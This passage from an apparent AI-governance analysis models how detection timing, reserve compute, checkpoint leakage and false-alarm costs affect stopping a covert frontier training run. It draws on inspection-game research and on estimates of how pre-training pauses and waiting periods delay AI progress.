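(1 − f) × T × (1 ÷ r − 1).

The table uses a run of 120 days and a response time of 30.

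| Detection | Stop | Fraction complete | Added delay, r = 1 | Added delay, r = 0.5 | Added delay, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Day 60 | 50% | None | 60 days | 540 days |
| Day 60 | Day 90 | 75% | None | 30 days | 270 days |
| Day 90 or later | Too late | 100% | None | None | None |

At r = 1, the violator has a second cluster as large as the first and loses only the time it takes to move the run, which the calculation does not include. At r = 0, it has no chips left, so it can neither finish training nor run the checkpoint until it gets more.

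The last useful day to detect the run is T − d, which here is day 90. A party that discovers the run on day 95 has caught it midway, with about a fifth of the work left, but cannot respond until day 125, after the run has finished. Cutting the response time to five days would move the last useful day to day 115.

The amount of reserve compute can matter more than the date of detection. With half the original chips in reserve (r = 0.5), detecting the run on its first day delays the model by 90 days. With a tenth in reserve (r = 0.1), detecting it on day 80 causes the same delay. Earlier detection also adds more delay when the reserve is smaller. Each day earlier adds nine days at r = 0.1, one day at r = 0.5 and none at r = 1.

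### If no copy got out

The table assumes that a checkpoint survives. If the other parties seize every copy, the violator has to start again, which takes T ÷ r days from the day of the stop. Let q be the chance that a copy left the site. The expected delay is then

T × (1 ÷ r − 1) + (t + d) × (1 − q ÷ r).

| Chance that a copy survives | r = 0.5, stop on day 60 | r = 0.5, stop on day 90 | r = 0.1, stop on day 60 | r = 0.1, stop on day 90 |
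|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 days | 210 days | 1,140 days | 1,170 days |
| 50% | 120 days | 120 days | 840 days | 720 days |
| 90% | 72 days | 48 days | 600 days | 360 days |
| 100% | 60 days | 30 days | 540 days | 270 days |

In the top row, the later stop causes the longer delay because, if no copy survives, a raid on day 90 destroys 90 days of work, while a raid on day 60 destroys only 60. In this model, an earlier stop is better only if q is greater than r.

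That would be a poor reason for a government to wait. With routine off-site backups, q is probably close to 1, and it rises with time. If a careful violator kept everything in one building and there was a 1% chance each day that someone took a copy out, the chance that a copy had left would be 45% by day 60 and 60% by day 90. With half the chips in reserve, the expected delay would then be about 126 days for a stop on day 60 and 103 days for a stop on day 90.

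### If the partial model is already useful

A violator can use its current checkpoint before training finishes. The harm this does depends on how capability grows during the run. As a rough guide, suppose a partial model can do √f times as much harm per day as the finished one. This is close to how ZGCM-1's programming scores improved during main training.

If the violator uses the checkpoint from the day of the stop until the finished model is ready, each day of delay prevents only 1 − √f of a day's harm.

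| Detection | Delay, r = 0.5 | Days of full harm prevented, r = 0.5 | Delay, r = 0.1 | Days of full harm prevented, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 90 days | 45 | 810 days | 405 |
| Day 30 | 60 days | 18 | 540 days | 158 |
| Day 60 | 30 days | 4 | 270 days | 36 |
| Day 90 | None | 0 | None | 0 |

Detection on day 30 causes twice as much delay as detection on day 60 but prevents more than four times as much harm. Late in the run, the violator already has most of what it wanted, so a delay only keeps it from getting the rest.

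A square root leaves out the large gains that some models make in mid-training and post-training. If the dangerous skill appears only in those last stages, the checkpoint does little harm and the plain delays are the better measure. If the skill appears early, the run must be detected earlier. A model that becomes dangerous at a fraction F of its run has to be stopped before day F × T, so it must be detected by day F × T − d. For a skill that appears 40% of the way through, that is day 18.

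Using a checkpoint also slows the violator's training, because chips that are running the model cannot train it. The delay is small if a few hundred agents are enough, but a violator that wanted hundreds of thousands would have to put off finishing the model.

### When to wait for better evidence

So far, the model treats every detection as correct. But an unexplained power load on day 30 may turn out to be a commercial data center, and analysts will usually know more by day 60. Acting early therefore carries a higher risk of accusing an innocent party.

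Let p be the chance, on the early evidence, that the forbidden run is real. Let C be the cost of a false accusation, measured in the days of delay that the accuser would give up to avoid it. If later evidence will settle the question, waiting is better when

(1 − p) × C > p × (delay from acting now − delay from acting later).

Waiting is better when the expected harm from accusing an innocent party exceeds the expected loss from giving a guilty one more time. Suppose analysts put the chance of guilt at 60% on day 30 and will be certain on day 60. With half the chips in reserve, waiting shortens the delay from 60 days to 30. Waiting is still better if a false accusation does more harm than losing 0.6 × 30 ÷ 0.4 = 45 days of delay.

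| Reserve compute | Delay lost by waiting from day 30 to day 60 | Waiting pays if C exceeds, at p = 60% | Waiting pays if C exceeds, at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | None | 0 days | 0 days |
| r = 0.5 | 30 days | 45 days | 270 days |
| r = 0.1 | 270 days | 405 days | 2,430 days |

Waiting to intervene does the least harm when the violator has plenty of reserve chips, because stopping the run would achieve little anyway. Once a chip register has reduced the reserve to a tenth, waiting makes sense only if stopping a run by mistake would be very harmful.

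Evidence on day 60 may also be wrong. If it misses 20% of real runs and wrongly confirms 5% of innocent ones, the 45 days in the table rise to about 57, and the 405 days to about 512. Waiting helps only if the new evidence comes before day 90, because after that the accuser can prove the violation but can't stop the run.

C depends heavily on what the accuser does. Bombing an innocent data center could start a war, but a five-day halt wastes only some chip time. If that loss is no worse than one day of delay, then at r = 0.5, halting at once is better than waiting whenever the chance of a real run is above about 3%. This assumes that the operator obeys and that inspectors can determine during the halt whether the run is real.

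A challenge also alerts a guilty operator, which may raise the chance that a copy gets out. With half the chips in reserve and a stop on day 60, raising that chance from 50% to 100% would halve the expected delay, from 120 days to 60. Inspectors can avoid giving a warning by arriving unannounced, but then they have to decide when to go.

### Inspection games

Mathematicians study that decision with inspection games, in which an inspector chooses when to look and an operator chooses when to cheat. In *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, Diamond (1982) gave the inspector a fixed number of visits in a set period and a loss that grows the longer a violation goes undetected. He looked for the schedule that minimizes the expected loss against the operator's best strategy, and solved the game exactly for the case where the loss is proportional to the delay.

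Inspectors should choose their visit dates at random. Suppose an inspector makes one visit during the year, and a thorough check at the end of the year reveals any violation. If the operator knows that the visit will come halfway through, it can start cheating just after New Year or just after the visit, and either way has about 182 days before detection.

*Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) solves the case of a single visit that the operator cannot observe. The inspector picks a random date between the first day and about day 231, with later dates in that window somewhat more likely. Visits after day 231 are not worthwhile because the final check comes soon anyway. The operator can then expect at most 1/e of the year, or 134 days, of undetected cheating. It starts cheating on the first day with 37% probability and otherwise picks a random later date.

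Rothenstein and Zamir also let the inspector make mistakes. In their formula, a visit that misses 20% of violations raises the expected time to detection from 134 days to 164. Adding a 5% chance of a false alarm raises it by only one more day. A false alarm adds delay because it reveals that the visit has taken place, so an operator that had not yet cheated can start immediately. The game does not count any harm from the false accusation itself.

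Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, studied an inspector who makes several visits and chooses each date only after the previous visit. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, compared this with fixing two dates at the start of the period, with European nuclear plants in mind. The inspector's schedule and both sides' expected results were the same under both approaches.

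In both versions, the operator can start cheating only at the beginning of the period or just after a visit. If inspectors never make mistakes, the best plan for two visits is to space them so that they divide the year into thirds, and a violation then lasts 122 days before someone detects it. The operator stays honest if the penalty for cheating is at least as large as the gain from 122 days of undetected cheating.

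These games also assume that false alarms harm both sides. An operator that follows the rules may still suffer from a mistaken accusation, which makes honesty less attractive. In Avenhaus and Krieger's formula, if each visit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a false alarm hurts the operator as much as losing 60 days of illegal gains, the necessary penalty rises from 122 days' worth of gains to 125. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that planners can ignore false alarms when they schedule inspections.

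That conclusion is less reliable for AI. The model requires a false alarm to harm each side less than a violation that lasts the entire period. This is reasonable when a false alarm results in extra paperwork at a nuclear plant, but one that leads to an airstrike or the collapse of the agreement could do far more harm.

False alarms also add up over many inspections. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) judges an inspection method by the average time until an alarm when the operator is honest and when it cheats. Suppose a weekly check has a 1% chance of accusing an honest site and a 50% chance of catching a dishonest one. On average, a cheating site is caught after two weeks, and an honest site goes almost two years without a false alarm. But an inspectorate that checks 1,000 honest sites will get about ten false alarms a week.

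### How the loss grows with delay

All the exact solutions above assume that each extra day of undetected cheating does the same damage as the one before. Rothenstein and Zamir had pollution in mind, where another day of sewage in a river adds about as much harm as the last.

For a training run, by contrast, the earliest delays in detection do the most damage. In the table of harm prevented, with half the chips in reserve, a stop could prevent up to 45 days of full harm. Delaying detection from day 0 to day 30 reduces that by 27 days, the next 30 days of delay reduce it by about 14, and the last 30 by only 4. After day 90, the run can no longer be stopped, and the loss from further delay comes from the use of the finished model.

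Diamond's general method covers curves like this, since it requires only that the loss be continuous and increase with delay. But the simple schedules assume that the loss is proportional to the delay, and they can be unsuitable if the loss has a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) studies games with a "critical time", the period within which inspectors must detect a violation. In the 120-day example, the critical time is 90 days.

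Two perfect, evenly spaced visits a year would find a run after 122 days, two days after it had finished. Three visits would leave gaps of 91 days, one day too long to stop the run. Four would shorten the gaps to 73 days, leaving about 17 days to spare. An inspectorate that tracked only the average time to detection would see steady improvement with each added visit and miss that only the fourth makes it possible to stop the run.

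The nuclear games also end with a check that is certain to find any violation, because inspectors measure the plant's material once a year. A count of chips might do the same for an AI agreement, but only if every chip were on the register.

### One run in a larger program

All these figures measure the delay to one model, which may have little effect on a program as a whole. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

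The AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, or about 5–7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The main reason is that the rest of Anthropic's research continues. *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the decision covers only pre-training. Researchers can still run experiments, use existing models to help them and improve those models through post-training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pre-trained models into AI that surpasses human researchers.

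Researchers also find better algorithms while a run is on hold. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company under a cap on pre-training would keep finding improvements it could not yet use, then catch up quickly once the cap was lifted. Likewise, the run that starts in January can use whatever Anthropic's researchers learned in December.

The group's estimates for other measures are much larger. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a company may use a new model for its own AI research, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Dean and Larsen propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable.

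| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Putting off one pre-training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model does AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait before each new model does AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

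The milestones differ and the estimates are very uncertain, so only their rough order matters. The waiting periods also assume that companies apply them to every new model for years or until the milestone, whereas the pre-training delay happens once. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model of AI progress and finds that even a 60-day wait for every new model would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would continue working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

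For a covert program, the nearest equivalent to Anthropic's delay is a halt that leaves the chips and staff in place. If 5–7% of the delay to a run carried over to the whole program, a 60-day delay to one run would set the program back three or four days.

That percentage does not apply if inspectors take the chips, because Anthropic kept its computing power and could use it for other work during the delay. A violator left with a tenth of its chips has to choose between finishing the run and doing experiments, so the whole program slows down. A small program may also depend much more on a single run than Anthropic does, especially if it has no earlier model good enough to help with the research.
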